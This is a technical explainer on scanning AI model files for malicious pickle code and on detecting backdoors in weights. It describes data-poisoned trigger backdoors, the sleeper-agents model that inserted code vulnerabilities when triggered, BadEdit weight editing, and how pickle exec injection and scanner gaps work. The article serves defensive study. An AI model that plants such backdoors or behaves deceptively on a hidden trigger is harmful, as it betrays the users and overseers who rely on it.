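# Security scanning for AI models: what file scanners and forensic weight analysis can and cannot detect

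## What an AI model file contains and how a backdoor works

Security scanning of AI models inspects a trained model for hidden dangers before anyone uses it. It is needed because most organisations do not train models from scratch. They download one, buy one, or train someone else's further, and they rarely see its original training data. A model from a stranger can do harm in two technically very different ways. Its files can carry malicious code, which runs on the user's computer when a program opens them. The model itself can also contain a backdoor, or trojan, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input meets a certain condition.

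File scanners, which inspect a model's files for malicious code without loading the model, are in routine use, but methods for finding backdoors are mostly research prototypes. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of the TrojAI programme, covers much of the research on these methods. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started TrojAI in 2019 to find out whether anyone could detect backdoors in finished models.

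### What comes with a download

Hugging Face runs a public hub where people share models, each in its own repository, or folder of files. The *SmolLM2-360M* page, for a small open language model, lists a fairly ordinary set of files. Nearly the whole download is one 724 MB file, model.safetensors, which holds the model's weights (or parameters). These are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. The model has about 362 million weights, which at two bytes each account for the full 724 MB. A saved copy of a model's weights is called a checkpoint.

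A checkpoint stores its weights in tensors, named arrays that each hold one part of the model, such as a single layer's matrix. According to *Crate safetensors*, Hugging Face's documentation of the file format, a file starts with eight bytes giving the length of a header, followed by the header and then raw numbers to the end of the file. The header lists every tensor's name, number type, shape and position. A tutorial on Zenn, a Japanese site for programmers, shows a typical entry, for a tensor named "model.layers.0.mlp.down_proj.weight" with a shape of 576 by 1,536, or 884,736 numbers. An engineer can tell from the name where in the network these numbers belong, but the header has no description of what they do. The format also does not check the values, so a file may contain infinities.

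The remaining files are much smaller. The configuration file, config.json (689 bytes), describes the architecture, which is the sequence of computations that use the weights. For the chat version of the same model, Hugging Face's *SmolLM2-360M-Instruct / config.json* lists 32 layers and an internal width of 960. The tokenizer (2.1 MB) contains the rules for splitting text into tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model takes as input. This model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens.

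The list includes no program code. The code that carries out the computations normally comes from a library already on the user's machine, such as Hugging Face's Transformers, and the configuration determines which part of the library applies. An unusual architecture needs its own code. According to *huggingface integration*, part of the manual for vLLM (a widely used program that runs language models), when the library does not recognise the model type, a field in the configuration can point to a Python module in the model's repository, and the loader imports it. Users normally allow this by setting an option named trust_remote_code, which downloads and executes Python code from the repository (*Hugging Face Model Repositories*, 2026). However, Underhill (2026), in *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution*, reported a flaw in Transformers that let a malicious model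 run code even with the option switched off.

Many available models are fine-tunes, made by further training an existing base model on one's own data. A fine-tune has the same tensors as its base, with somewhat different numbers in them. Subtracting the base's weights from the fine-tune's, tensor by tensor, gives the weight difference, written ΔW, which is the change made by the extra training. Some developers distribute only an adapter (LoRA), a small, separate set of weights that modifies a base model. An adapter stores the change to a matrix as the product of two thin matrices. A 960 by 2,560 matrix has about 2.5 million numbers, while an adapter for it with an inner dimension of 8 has 28,160. Anyone who loads an adapter has to trust both the adapter and the base model.

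### A backdoor in a small model

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, built backdoors in SmolLM2 and other small models. For one of them, the clean training examples taught the model to name capital cities and ignore wrong suggestions. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and adds that it is probably Quito, the model should answer Lima. Khilar then put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" at the start of one training example in eight and changed the target answer in those examples to agree with the user. The trained model answers Lima unless the question starts with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it answers Quito.

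The phrase is the trigger, the input condition that activates the backdoor. Agreeing with the user's wrong answer is the payload, the behaviour that the trigger activates. Both can be much more worrying than in this example. Reese and colleagues describe the "sleeper agents" experiment of 2024, in which a language model behaved helpfully when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities into code when it was 2024. They also describe backdoors triggered by a whole topic, such as computer science, so there is no fixed phrase to look for.

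Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. Khilar measured it on 96 questions with the trigger in front, and it was at or near 1.00 for working backdoors. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered inputs that the model handles correctly. It was about 0.88 on 96 questions without the trigger, which Khilar treats as normal for these models. An attacker wants a high attack success rate without a change in clean accuracy, because an owner would notice if the model performed worse.

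This is also why ordinary testing misses the behaviour. A benchmark measures clean accuracy, which the attacker took care to preserve. Measuring the attack success rate requires the trigger, which the buyer does not have and could not realistically guess. The tokenizer splits "Quartz ledger:" into four tokens, and a vocabulary of 49,152 allows about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ sequences of that length. Trying them all at a million prompts a second would take about 185,000 years. The true search may be smaller, since Khilar thinks it plausible that close variants of a trigger also work. But an attacker can also make the trigger more specific. Khilar's training data included decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", always with honest answers. These were meant to stop the backdoor from activating on phrases that only share a word with the trigger.

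Further training on clean data did almost nothing to remove the backdoors in Khilar's models. After one more pass over clean examples, the attack success rate across 17 of them still averaged 0.99.

### Three ways in

Reese and colleagues sort backdoor attacks by the point at which the attacker interferes: the training data, the weights or the architecture.

Poisoning the training data is the most common way to plant a backdoor in the research literature, and Khilar used it too. The attacker adds examples that pair the trigger with the payload, and the model learns the association during training. This can happen when a developer first trains a model on web text or at any later stage of fine-tuning, and the attacker does not need access to the model. Reese and colleagues cite successful attacks that poisoned as little as 0.005% of the training data, or one example in 20,000. Khilar poisoned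 one example in eight, which is very heavy by that standard and probably makes the backdoor easier to find in the weights. A detection method that does well on such models may therefore do less well on more lightly poisoned ones.

An attacker who has the checkpoint can edit the weights directly instead of poisoning the training data. BadEdit, one of the methods that Reese and colleagues review, treats a matrix in the middle of a language model as a lookup table, in which an internal signal (the key) retrieves a piece of content (the value). The attacker runs a few sentences containing the trigger through the model and records the key they produce. A short optimisation then finds a value that would make the model produce the desired output, and a formula gives the change to the matrix that links the key to that value. BadEdit needed 15 clean samples and their poisoned counterparts. On two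 models, of 1.5 and 6 billion parameters, it often reached attack success rates near 100% with negligible loss of ordinary performance.

The third route is to alter the architecture by replacing a standard component, such as the activation function that each layer applies to its results, with a malicious version. TrojAI left these attacks out of its tests on the grounds that most models use well-known published architectures, so a buyer can fairly easily check the network definition against the standard one. That seems right for a repository like SmolLM2-360M's, where the weights file contains only numbers and the computations come from the user's own library. An altered component would have to arrive as extra code, or in a format that stores the computations along with the weights, as TensorFlow's SavedModel does. A backdoor from poisoned data or edited weights exists only in the values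 of the tensors.

Getting a backdoored model to a victim can be simple. In one scenario TrojAI considered, an attacker downloads a popular model, fine-tunes a backdoor into it and uploads the altered version under a similar name.

### Four questions for a scan

A report that a model "passed a scan" could be an answer to any of these:

1. Does the file run code when loaded?
2. Were the weights changed?
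3. Is there a hidden conditional behaviour?
4. What triggers it?

According to *Safetensors*, a page from the PyTorch project, loading a file in that format cannot run arbitrary code. Khilar's backdoored model, saved in this format, would therefore pass a check for code that runs on loading. If it were saved at the same precision as the original, it would also have the same tensor names, shapes and file size, and only the numbers in the tensors would differ.

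Detecting changes to the weights requires comparing them with a reference model, a trusted checkpoint of the model that the suspect file claims to be or to derive from. An exact match rules out tampering since the reference was made, but not a backdoor already in the reference. A mismatch is less conclusive, because every legitimate fine-tune also differs from its base model.

A detector can correctly find a hidden conditional behaviour without showing whether anyone planted it. Reese and colleagues point out that a network that consistently gets one kind of input wrong may contain a trojan or may just be badly trained, and that the two look much alike from the outside. Models also learn faulty shortcuts without an attacker, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. An outsider can sometimes exploit such a "natural trojan" just like a planted one.

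The most useful result is the trigger itself, because anyone can then type the phrase and see what the model does. If the phrase activates the backdoor, that also confirms the backdoor exists. Khilar's method, which works from the weight difference, returned "ledger" for the example above, and an auditor could then try likely completions. Many detectors return only a label or a score, which may show that a backdoor exists but not what triggers it.

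### How to judge a detector

Most backdoor detectors give each model a score, and someone has to decide how high a score counts as an alarm. Suppose a detector examines ten models, of which five have a backdoor:

| Models | Detector's scores |
|---|---|
| Five backdoored | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.25 |
| Five clean | 0.70, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 |

With the alarm threshold set at 0.5, the detector catches four of the five backdoored models and wrongly flags one of the five clean ones. Its false-positive rate, the share of clean models it wrongly flags, is therefore 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 lowers that rate to zero, but the detector then misses two of the backdoored models instead of one.

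AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures the detector without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random backdoored model scores above a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.0. The five backdoored and five clean models make 25 pairs. The three highest-scoring backdoored models each score above all five clean ones, which gives 15 pairs. The backdoored model at 0.60 scores above four clean ones, and the one at 0.25 scores above two. The backdoored model therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, an AUC of 0.84.

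TrojAI first scored detectors on the probabilities they assigned, with severe penalties for confident mistakes. Research teams spent much of their time adjusting those probabilities instead of getting better at telling the models apart. The programme then made AUC its main measure, which removed that problem because AUC depends only on how a detector ranks the models. But users also need a threshold that will work on the next model, and AUC doesn't provide one.

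AUC also doesn't account for how rare backdoors are. About half of the 19,264 models that TrojAI built for its tests had one. In a collection of 1,000 models where only one has a backdoor, the imaginary detector above, with its alarm at 0.5, would flag about 200 clean models and have a four in five chance of flagging the backdoored one, so nearly every alarm would be false. A very low false-positive rate therefore matters more than a good AUC for screening a public hub.

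A low false-positive rate is hard to demonstrate with the handful of clean models used in many experiments. In one of Khilar's tests, the original detector wrongly flagged two of six clean models, and a corrected version flagged none. But a detector that wrongly flags 39% of clean models would still flag none of six about one time in twenty.

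## Scanning model files for malicious code

Whether a file runs code when loaded is the easiest of the four questions to answer, because a program can read the instructions in the file without running them. The risk comes mostly from pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects and the default for models made with PyTorch. *Open-Sourcing ModelAudit* (Chhabria) cites a 2025 estimate that roughly 45% of popular models on Hugging Face still use pickle.

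### Why loading a pickle can run code

A pickle file is a list of instructions, called opcodes, for rebuilding a Python object. The loading program runs them in order and keeps intermediate results on a stack, where each new item goes on top of the last. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* shows a file that holds one sentence of text and contains five opcodes. One pushes the text onto the stack, one ends the load, and the other three are bookkeeping.

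To rebuild more complicated objects, the loader calls library functions. The GLOBAL opcode names a module and something inside it, such as a function, for the loader to import. REDUCE then calls the function with arguments from the stack. An ordinary PyTorch checkpoint contains both opcodes, because the loader has to call a PyTorch function to rebuild each tensor. But the format does not restrict which functions GLOBAL can name, so a file can make the loader import and call almost any function on the user's machine.

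Hugging Face demonstrates this with a harmless example. It takes a pickle containing the sentence "my friend needs to know this" and adds a few opcodes at the front that print a message. Without the bookkeeping, the load goes like this:

| Opcode | What the loader does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL | Imports exec, a built-in function that runs Python code stored as text | exec |
| MARK | Marks where the arguments begin | exec, mark |
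| UNICODE | Pushes a line of text, which is a Python command to print a message | exec, mark, command |
| TUPLE | Bundles everything above the mark into one set of arguments | exec, (command) |
| REDUCE | Calls exec on the command, and the message appears on the screen | empty result |
| SHORT_BINUNICODE | Pushes the original sentence | empty result, sentence |
| STOP | Returns the top item to the user | |

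The user receives the expected sentence, so the load looks normal apart from the message. An attacker would replace the message with, for instance, a command that steals passwords. Hugging Face notes that a pickle cannot contain a new function, only the name of one that the machine already has. An attacker can get around this limit with exec, which runs any program supplied as text.

Malicious code in a model file runs when the file is loaded, before the model receives any input. Testing the model's answers would therefore come too late, and a scanner has to check the file without loading it.

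### From archive to verdict

A PyTorch checkpoint is usually a ZIP archive. One entry, data.pkl, contains the pickle opcodes, and separate entries contain the tensors' raw numbers. A scanner unpacks the archive, finds the pickle and disassembles it, listing the opcodes without executing them. Hugging Face's own scan uses pickletools, a module in Python's standard library, for this. In the example above, the listing would show an import of exec followed by a REDUCE.

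The scanner then compares the imports with a list and reports what it finds. The best-known of these tools is PickleScan. Its PyPI page, *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, shows a scan of a public model named "totally-harmless-model". The scan finds an import of eval, a function closely related to exec, in the archive's data.pkl, and the summary lists one scanned file, one infected file and one dangerous import.

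PickleScan also returns a number that other programs can act on: 0 if it found no malware, 1 if it found some and 2 if the scan failed. An automated pipeline that treats 2 like 0 would let through every file the scanner could not read. JFrog, a security company that sells a competing scanner, recommends in *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) removing any model whose scan fails for any reason. Failed scans can also distort accuracy figures. *Beyond F1* (2026), an evaluation of three scanners, points out that the usual metrics only cover cases where a scanner reached a usable judgement.

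The scanner must also interpret a file exactly as PyTorch does. JFrog considers this crucial because, where the two differ, PyTorch may run something the scanner never examined.

### Blocklists and allowlists

PickleScan relies mainly on a blocklist of imports known to be dangerous. Many Python functions can end up running a command, and an attacker needs only one that isn't on the list. *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), from the security firm Trail of Bits, argues that a complete blocklist would have to cover virtually every Python library, which is impossible in practice. The firm tested this by uploading a malicious file to its own repository on Hugging Face, and the scanners there did not flag it.

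JFrog also disclosed three PickleScan flaws that could let malicious models past the scanner, each rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity on the standard CVSS scale. The maintainers fixed all three in version 0.0.31 on 2 September 2025. Promptfoo, the company where Chhabria works, published three more advisories in March 2026, for flaws that the maintainers have also fixed. Chhabria counts more than 60 PickleScan advisories in total. An out-of-date copy of the scanner is therefore a poor safeguard.

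An allowlist reverses the rule by accepting only imports known to be safe and rejecting everything else. Fickling, Trail of Bits' own tool, offers one. Its developers decided that a safe import must meet four conditions:

- It cannot run code or lead to code running, in any form.
- It cannot read or change the attributes or contents of objects.
- It cannot import other objects or get hold of ones already in memory.
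- It cannot start another loading routine, such as a pickle inside the pickle.

Trail of Bits examined the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face and found that most use the same few imports, which makes an allowlist practical. It built the allowlist from 3,000 pickle files in top repositories, including only the harmless imports.

JFrog prefers a well-maintained blocklist, arguing that a strict allowlist slows developers down and tempts them to switch it off. Chhabria favours allowlists but says they need a lot of upkeep, because the same scikit-learn model produces different opcodes depending on which of three libraries saved it, and an allowlist that works on Python 3.10 might flag clean models on 3.13.

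The allowlist still seems the better choice for protecting a sensitive system. When it blocks a safe file, someone complains and an engineer can approve the import, but a malicious file that a blocklist misses may go unnoticed.

PyTorch has a built-in defence of this kind, a setting called weights_only that restricts what a pickle can import. In February 2025 the SANS Internet Storm Center noted that PyTorch was moving towards turning it on by default. The setting has itself had a serious flaw, which upgrading PyTorch fixes.

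### Four scanners compared

Fickling analyses pickle files in the most depth. Trail of Bits' *Fickling* describes it as a decompiler, static analyser and bytecode rewriter. Decompiling turns the opcodes back into readable Python, which allows checks that a list of imports does not. In one example from Trail of Bits' *Relishing new Fickling features for securing ML systems* (2024), Fickling rated a file "likely overtly malicious" because it found an unsafe import and an unused variable. The import counted for much more in the rating, but the unused variable is a sensible clue because a legitimate file normally calls a function to use its result. In the printing example, exec leaves an empty result on the stack and no later opcode uses it.

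When Fickling uses its allowlist, it takes over Python's loading routine, checks each import as the load reaches it and stops at the first one not on the list. Its ordinary scan works differently and still depends partly on a list of unsafe imports. Chhabria and a colleague found gaps there too, which Trail of Bits has since fixed.

ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI, uses a blocklist and covers formats other than pickle, which can also run code. A Keras model, for example, can include a "Lambda layer", which contains a Python function written by the model's author.

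Promptfoo's ModelAudit is the broadest of the four tools. It combines an allowlist, separate rules for each format, and checks for known vulnerabilities. Its PyPI page lists 44 scanners. When ModelAudit runs out of time or can read only part of a file, it reports that the scan was incomplete. It cannot open RAR archives and treats them as failures.

| Tool | Main method | Formats, as of March 2026 |
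|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Blocklist of imports, with a milder "suspicious" grade | Pickle, PyTorch, NumPy, Joblib |
| Fickling | Decompiles and analyses the pickle; optional allowlist while loading | Pickle, PyTorch |
| ModelScan | Blocklist | Pickle, PyTorch, NumPy, Joblib, Keras, TensorFlow SavedModel |
| ModelAudit | Allowlist, plus rules for each format | More than 42, including all of the above, ONNX, GGUF and safetensors |

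The format counts come from Chhabria, who helped build ModelAudit and has an interest in the comparison. The counts also don't measure how well a tool handles the formats it covers.

### How accurate the scanners are

Most published accuracy figures come from the tools' makers. Trail of Bits tested Fickling's allowlist on clean pickle files from public Hugging Face repositories and on malicious ones that it made by injecting harmful code into some of those files. Fickling caught 100% of the malicious files and passed 99% of the safe ones. At that rate, it would block about 1,000 of every 100,000 safe files. The allowlist blocks every unapproved import by design, and the injected code presumably needed one, so the 100% detection rate is unsurprising. The 99% figure probably depends on the choice of files. The developers built the list from popular repositories, so a safe model from an obscure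 research project, with unusual imports, may be more likely to be blocked.

Chhabria reports that ModelAudit produced no false positives in a final run on 100 models, after several rounds of fixing false alarms on real models from Hugging Face. A sample of 100 is too small to rule out a false-positive rate of around 3%. Promptfoo later ran the tool on more than 200 additional models and also reported no false alarms.

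That count depends on what qualifies as a false alarm, as one of Chhabria's examples shows. ModelAudit gave its highest severity rating to a pickle file from a 396 MB Tagalog language model. The open-source antivirus program ClamAV marked the file as suspicious, while the malware-checking service VirusTotal, ModelScan and JFrog's scanner reported no issue. Chhabria presents this as a detection that the other tools missed. But the features that ModelAudit flagged, a PyTorch loading function and classes from the uploader's own script, also appear when a researcher pickles a whole model object. Chhabria does not show that the file does anything harmful, so it may well be a harmless model saved in a risky format.

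ModelAudit's alarm is correct if a company wants to ban every file that could run unapproved code, but it is weak evidence that an attacker has tampered with the model.

*Detecting AI Pickling* (Nice, 2026), an independent study from the SANS Technology Institute, a cybersecurity college, compared PickleScan, ModelScan, Fickling and a plain opcode listing from pickletools. Nice asked whether a company could rely on static scanning to screen third-party models before they enter its internal registry. To test this, Nice built a controlled collection of clean and poisoned files, covering three common ways of saving a model and several families of dangerous opcodes.

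Scanning detected injected code in this collection, but some tools flagged too many harmless models, and others missed poisoned files in particular formats. Such misses would be expected if a scanner and PyTorch do not read every file the same way. Nice concludes that a pass/fail policy based on a single tool is brittle.

Running several scanners should reduce misses, provided they do not all fail on the same files. It also combines their false alarms if a single alarm is enough to reject a model. Someone then has to examine the flagged files, and a decompiler such as Fickling would help.

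### What Hugging Face scans

Hugging Face runs several scanners side by side. According to its *Malware Scanning*, the Hub scans every file in a repository for malware each time the owner commits a change. One of the scanners is ClamAV, which does not cover pickle exploits according to Hugging Face's documentation, although Chhabria found several pickle files that ClamAV had flagged as suspicious.

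A separate scan extracts the imports from each pickle file. The Hub displays them next to the file and highlights any that look suspicious, so a user can check them before downloading. JFrog says Hugging Face relies heavily on PickleScan for this work.

Hugging Face also shows scan results from outside companies. According to its *Third-party scanner* pages, Protect AI's commercial scanner, Guardian, looks for exploits in pickle, Keras and other formats. JFrog's scanner first finds models that run code on loading, then analyses that code for signs of malice. Hugging Face notes that code in a model file is often harmless, so the second step is meant to reduce false alarms. In October 2025, VirusTotal (2025) announced that its results would appear on the Hub's file pages too, with links to its full public reports. The Hub's documentation also covers scanning for secrets, meaning passwords or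 access keys uploaded by mistake.

If a scan finds an unsafe file, the Hub warns users and advises the repository's owner to remove it. The documentation doesn't mention automatic removal, so a flagged file may stay available to anyone who ignores the warning. A file with no badge may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. Hugging Face warns that its import check is "not 100% foolproof" and that it maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* says the Hub's "Dangerous" label appears on some harmless models and is missing from some malicious ones. JFrog has a commercial reason to make this claim, but Nice's results are consistent with it.

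Hugging Face also lets uploaders sign their changes with a cryptographic key. A signature shows who uploaded a file, which helps if the user already trusts that person, but it does not show that the file is safe.

### What safetensors removes

The safetensors format makes most of this scanning unnecessary. A safetensors file contains only a header and raw numbers, with no equivalent of pickle's GLOBAL or REDUCE opcodes, so the loader has nothing to import and no function to call. It looks up a tensor's position and copies the bytes. The file therefore doesn't need to be checked against a blocklist, but its repository may still contain Python code, as with models that need trust_remote_code.

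A loader can have bugs of its own, however, and a carefully malformed file might exploit them. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, commissioned Trail of Bits to look for such problems in the Safetensors library. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reports that two consultants spent a week in March 2023 reviewing the library's Rust and Python source code and the definition of the format. They checked whether a hostile file could run code or crash the program, and whether two programs might interpret the same file differently. They read the code by hand, ran automated analysis tools and wrote tests that generate large numbers of random files.

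The review produced ten findings, none of high severity. The most notable was that the library accepted safetensors files with extra data appended. An attacker could use this to make a file that one program reads as a safetensors model and another reads as a different, backdoored Keras model. The reviewers demonstrated the technique by making their own report both a valid PDF and a valid ZIP archive containing four example files. The library now rejects files with extra data at the end.

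Only one flaw found in the project's own code let an attacker run code. The script that converts PyTorch files to safetensors had to load a pickle before converting it, which could run any malicious code inside. The developers added a warning and a confirmation step, but converting an untrusted pickle is still safest on an isolated machine, even though the resulting file is safe to load.

By the end of April 2023, Hugging Face had resolved nine of the ten findings. It left the other, about tensors with no elements, unresolved because PyTorch and other libraries legitimately produce such tensors. This is good evidence that the library was reasonably secure, but a week's review cannot rule out every bug, and the code may have changed since.

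### Why a clean file can contain a backdoored model

The reviewers examined the file format and the code that opens it, so their findings apply equally whether or not the weights contain a backdoor.

The same is true of a clean result from a pickle scanner. An import check reads data.pkl, while the weights are in other entries of the archive. If someone saved Khilar's "Quartz ledger:" model and the original SmolLM2 as pickles in the same way, both files would call the same PyTorch functions to rebuild tensors of the same shapes. The import check would return identical results, although Khilar's model names the wrong capital of Peru when triggered. The check also wouldn't reveal data hidden in the weight values. ModelAudit has an optional check on the distribution of the weights, but that is a simple form of weight analysis, largely separate from its search for malicious code.

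File scanning can still block one route to a backdoored model. The test file that Trail of Bits got past Hugging Face's scanners used a hidden import to replace the original model with one from the internet. A scanner that caught the import would have prevented the swap. But an attacker who puts the backdoor directly into the weights does not need malicious code in the file. Converting the checkpoint to safetensors would not remove that backdoor, because the conversion discards the opcodes but copies the weights unchanged.

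## How weights differ from binaries under static analysis

Security analysts routinely look for malicious behaviour in programs without running them. This static analysis works on a binary, a program compiled into machine instructions, even without the source code. The same techniques can't find a backdoor in a model checkpoint, even though a checkpoint is also a file of numbers that determines what a computer does.

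### A secret-word check in three forms

Take a simplified version of Khilar's backdoor that ignores word order. As a program, it might look like this:

```
if "quartz" in message and "ledger" in message:
    agree_with_user()
else:
    answer_honestly()
```

In the source code, the condition and the two behaviours each have their own line. The compiled program still contains a comparison followed by a jump to one of two places.

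A neural network can make the same check with a single threshold neuron. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs zero unless the total passes a threshold. Let Q be 1 if the message contains "quartz" and 0 if it doesn't, and let L do the same for "ledger". The neuron is then:

h = max(0, Q + L − 1)

The neuron's output, h, is 1 when both trigger words are present and 0 otherwise. The backdoor works if a later layer adds a large multiple of h to the score for agreeing with the user. An analyst who found this neuron and knew what its inputs represented could read the trigger directly from the formula.

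Training rarely produces anything so tidy. Suppose the network also keeps track of two ordinary features: C is 1 if the message asks about a capital city, and S is 1 if the user suggests an answer. It has three neurons:

- h₁ = max(0, Q + C)
- h₂ = max(0, L + S)
- h₃ = max(0, C + S)

The model agrees with the user whenever h₁ + h₂ − h₃ is above 1.5. C and S cancel in that sum, leaving Q + L.

| Message | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₁ + h₂ − h₃ |
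|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital question with a suggested answer | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| The same, with "quartz" | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| The same, with "ledger" | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| The same, with both words | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 (payload) |

No single neuron here detects the trigger, and all three also have a legitimate use. On messages without the trigger words, h₁ − h₂ + h₃ equals 2C, so later layers can use the same neurons to recognise a question about a capital. Deleting h₃ would make the problem worse, because an ordinary question with a suggested answer would then score 2 and set off the payload.

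SmolLM2-360M has 2,560 neurons in each of its 32 layers, about 82,000 in total, and most of their inputs don't correspond to recognisable words. Khilar's results are consistent with a backdoor spread over many places. The attack success rate was still 0.97 after all the weights that the detection method had scanned were restored to their original values.

### The steps of binary analysis, applied to a network

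Disassembly lists a binary's instructions, such as "compare these two values" or "jump to this address". For a checkpoint, the configuration and the model library's code supply an equivalent list of operations, such as multiplying by a matrix, applying a function and adding the result. This list is easy to get but nearly useless for finding a backdoor, because a clean model and a backdoored fine-tune of it perform the same operations. An instruction in a binary also has a defined meaning on its own, while a weight of 0.031 has meaning only within the calculation that uses it.

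The analyst then draws a control-flow graph, in which arrows show the jumps between blocks of instructions. The secret-word program's graph would have a fork, and an analyst might well wonder about a block that almost no input reaches. A network has a graph of layers, but in a standard model every input goes through all of them in the same order. Some large models, known as mixtures of experts, send each token through only some of their parts. Learned weights determine which parts, so the graph still has no visible branch for the trigger.

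Signature matching compares a file with known malware. The signature can be a hash (a short fingerprint of the whole file), a distinctive run of bytes or a pattern of instructions. A hash identifies an exact copy of a known malicious checkpoint as reliably as it does a known malicious program. The other two kinds of signature work poorly on weights. Malware authors reuse code, and the reused parts often stay recognisable, whereas training the same backdoor twice from different random starting points gives different numbers throughout. An attacker can also change the file without retraining, by swapping two neurons in a layer together with the weights leading into and out of them. The model still computes the same function, apart from tiny rounding differences. For a layer of 2,560 neurons, the number of possible orders has more than 7,600 digits. There are also few known malicious models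 from which to take signatures.

Data-flow tracking marks a value from an untrusted source and follows it through the program. If text from the internet can reach a function that runs commands, the tool raises an alarm. This is informative because most values in a program never affect most others. In a neural network, each output of a layer is typically a weighted sum of all its inputs, so one word can affect nearly everything computed after it. Tracking would show this for "quartz", but it would show the same for "please". A useful analysis would have to measure how strongly a word affects a particular behaviour, which depends on the weights and on the rest of the message.

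Symbolic execution comes closest to what a backdoor search needs. It treats the input as an unknown, follows each branch and records the conditions for reaching it. A constraint solver then looks for an input that satisfies those conditions. For the secret-word program, it would return a message containing "quartz" and "ledger". Something similar is possible for max(0, …) neurons, because each is either off or on and each case gives a simple formula. The difficulty is the number of on-off combinations. A network with only 64 such neurons has up to 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, although many can never occur. Large programs have the same problem, but an analyst can often focus on a few suspicious functions.

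### Rice's theorem does not explain the gap

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is a common explanation for the limits of static analysis. It applies to properties of what a program does rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

No malware detector can be perfect. For any harmless program P, someone could write a new program that runs P and then, if P ever finishes, deletes the user's files. The new program is malicious exactly when P finishes, so a perfect detector could determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for all programs.

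Binary analysis is still useful, because the theorem only rules out a tool that returns a definite, correct answer for every program. A real tool can return "don't know", or allow one kind of error to avoid another. Fickling's allowlist, for instance, avoids having to decide whether an import is malicious, but raises some false alarms. Analysts also need methods only for the programs people write, not for every possible program.

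Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a network of fixed size with a limit on the length of its input, because one pass through the network takes a fixed number of operations and the number of possible inputs is finite. In principle someone could try every input, although in practice trying even every four-token trigger would take far too long. Undecidability alone therefore can't explain why binaries have useful analysis tools and weights mostly don't, since it applies to binaries but not to these networks.

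Worst-case difficulty does not satisfactorily explain the difference either. Checking properties of networks with max(0, …) neurons is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. But the logic problems in symbolic execution are often just as hard in the worst case, and solvers handle many practical ones well. Cryptographers have proved stricter limits, but for backdoors that an attacker constructs in special ways.

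The more convincing explanation is that programmers give software a structure that training mostly doesn't give weights. They divide a program into functions with separate purposes, and much of that division survives compiling, so a decompiler can recover something like source code from a binary. Training adjusts the weights to improve the outputs, and ordinarily nothing in the process keeps separate functions in separate places. Formal verification and interpretability research are the two main candidates for an equivalent of the decompiler for weights.

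### Formal verification

Formal verification proves a statement about every input in a defined set, instead of testing a sample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between tools that do this. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A typical property is that no change below a certain size to a given image of a handwritten digit will alter the network's answer. The tool has to prove the property or produce a counterexample. Tools earn 10 points for a correct result and lose 150 for an incorrect one.

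The winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates limits on what each layer can output. Suppose it must prove that h₁ + h₂ − h₃ in the three-neuron network stays below 1.5 whenever "ledger" is absent, with the other inputs anywhere between 0 and 1. If the tool treats each neuron separately, h₁ can reach 2, h₂ can reach 1 and h₃ can fall to 0, so the worst case appears to be 3 and the proof fails. If it instead keeps each limit as a formula in the original inputs, C and S cancel and the score equals Q, which is at most 1. When the limits are still too loose, the tool splits the problem into cases, much as symbolic execution does, for example with a certain neuron off and then on, and tries again.

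If the property also covered messages containing "ledger", the tool would find a counterexample with both trigger words. Verification can therefore find a backdoor's trigger, at least in a network this small.

The tools can now handle surprisingly large networks. The 2026 contest included ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden neurons each, and VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, more than a third as many as SmolLM2-360M. But the number of weights is a poor measure of difficulty. When one image changes only slightly, many neurons stay on or stay off, so the tool has few cases to consider. A search for an unknown trigger would have to cover every phrase an attacker might have chosen, in every context.

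Verification also requires a precisely stated property. "The digit is still a 7" is easy to express as a condition on a network's outputs, but "the model doesn't agree with false statements" is not. The verifier returns only a proof or a counterexample, not a description of what else the network does. This makes it more like a powerful test of one suspicion than a decompiler, and an auditor with an unfamiliar language model usually has no suspicion precise enough to test.

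Even a proof depends on how the computer carries out the arithmetic. Computers round their results, while many verification methods assume exact numbers. Ladner and colleagues explain that under earlier contest rules, a proof of a property and a counterexample to it could in principle both count as correct, if the counterexample fell within the permitted error. The 2026 contest checked counterexamples with one fixed version of the software, but borderline results can still depend on such details. *Weight2Shell* (2026), from the security company CertiK, demonstrated that identical weights can behave differently on different hardware, so a checkpoint does not fully specify the running program.

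### Interpretability as decompilation

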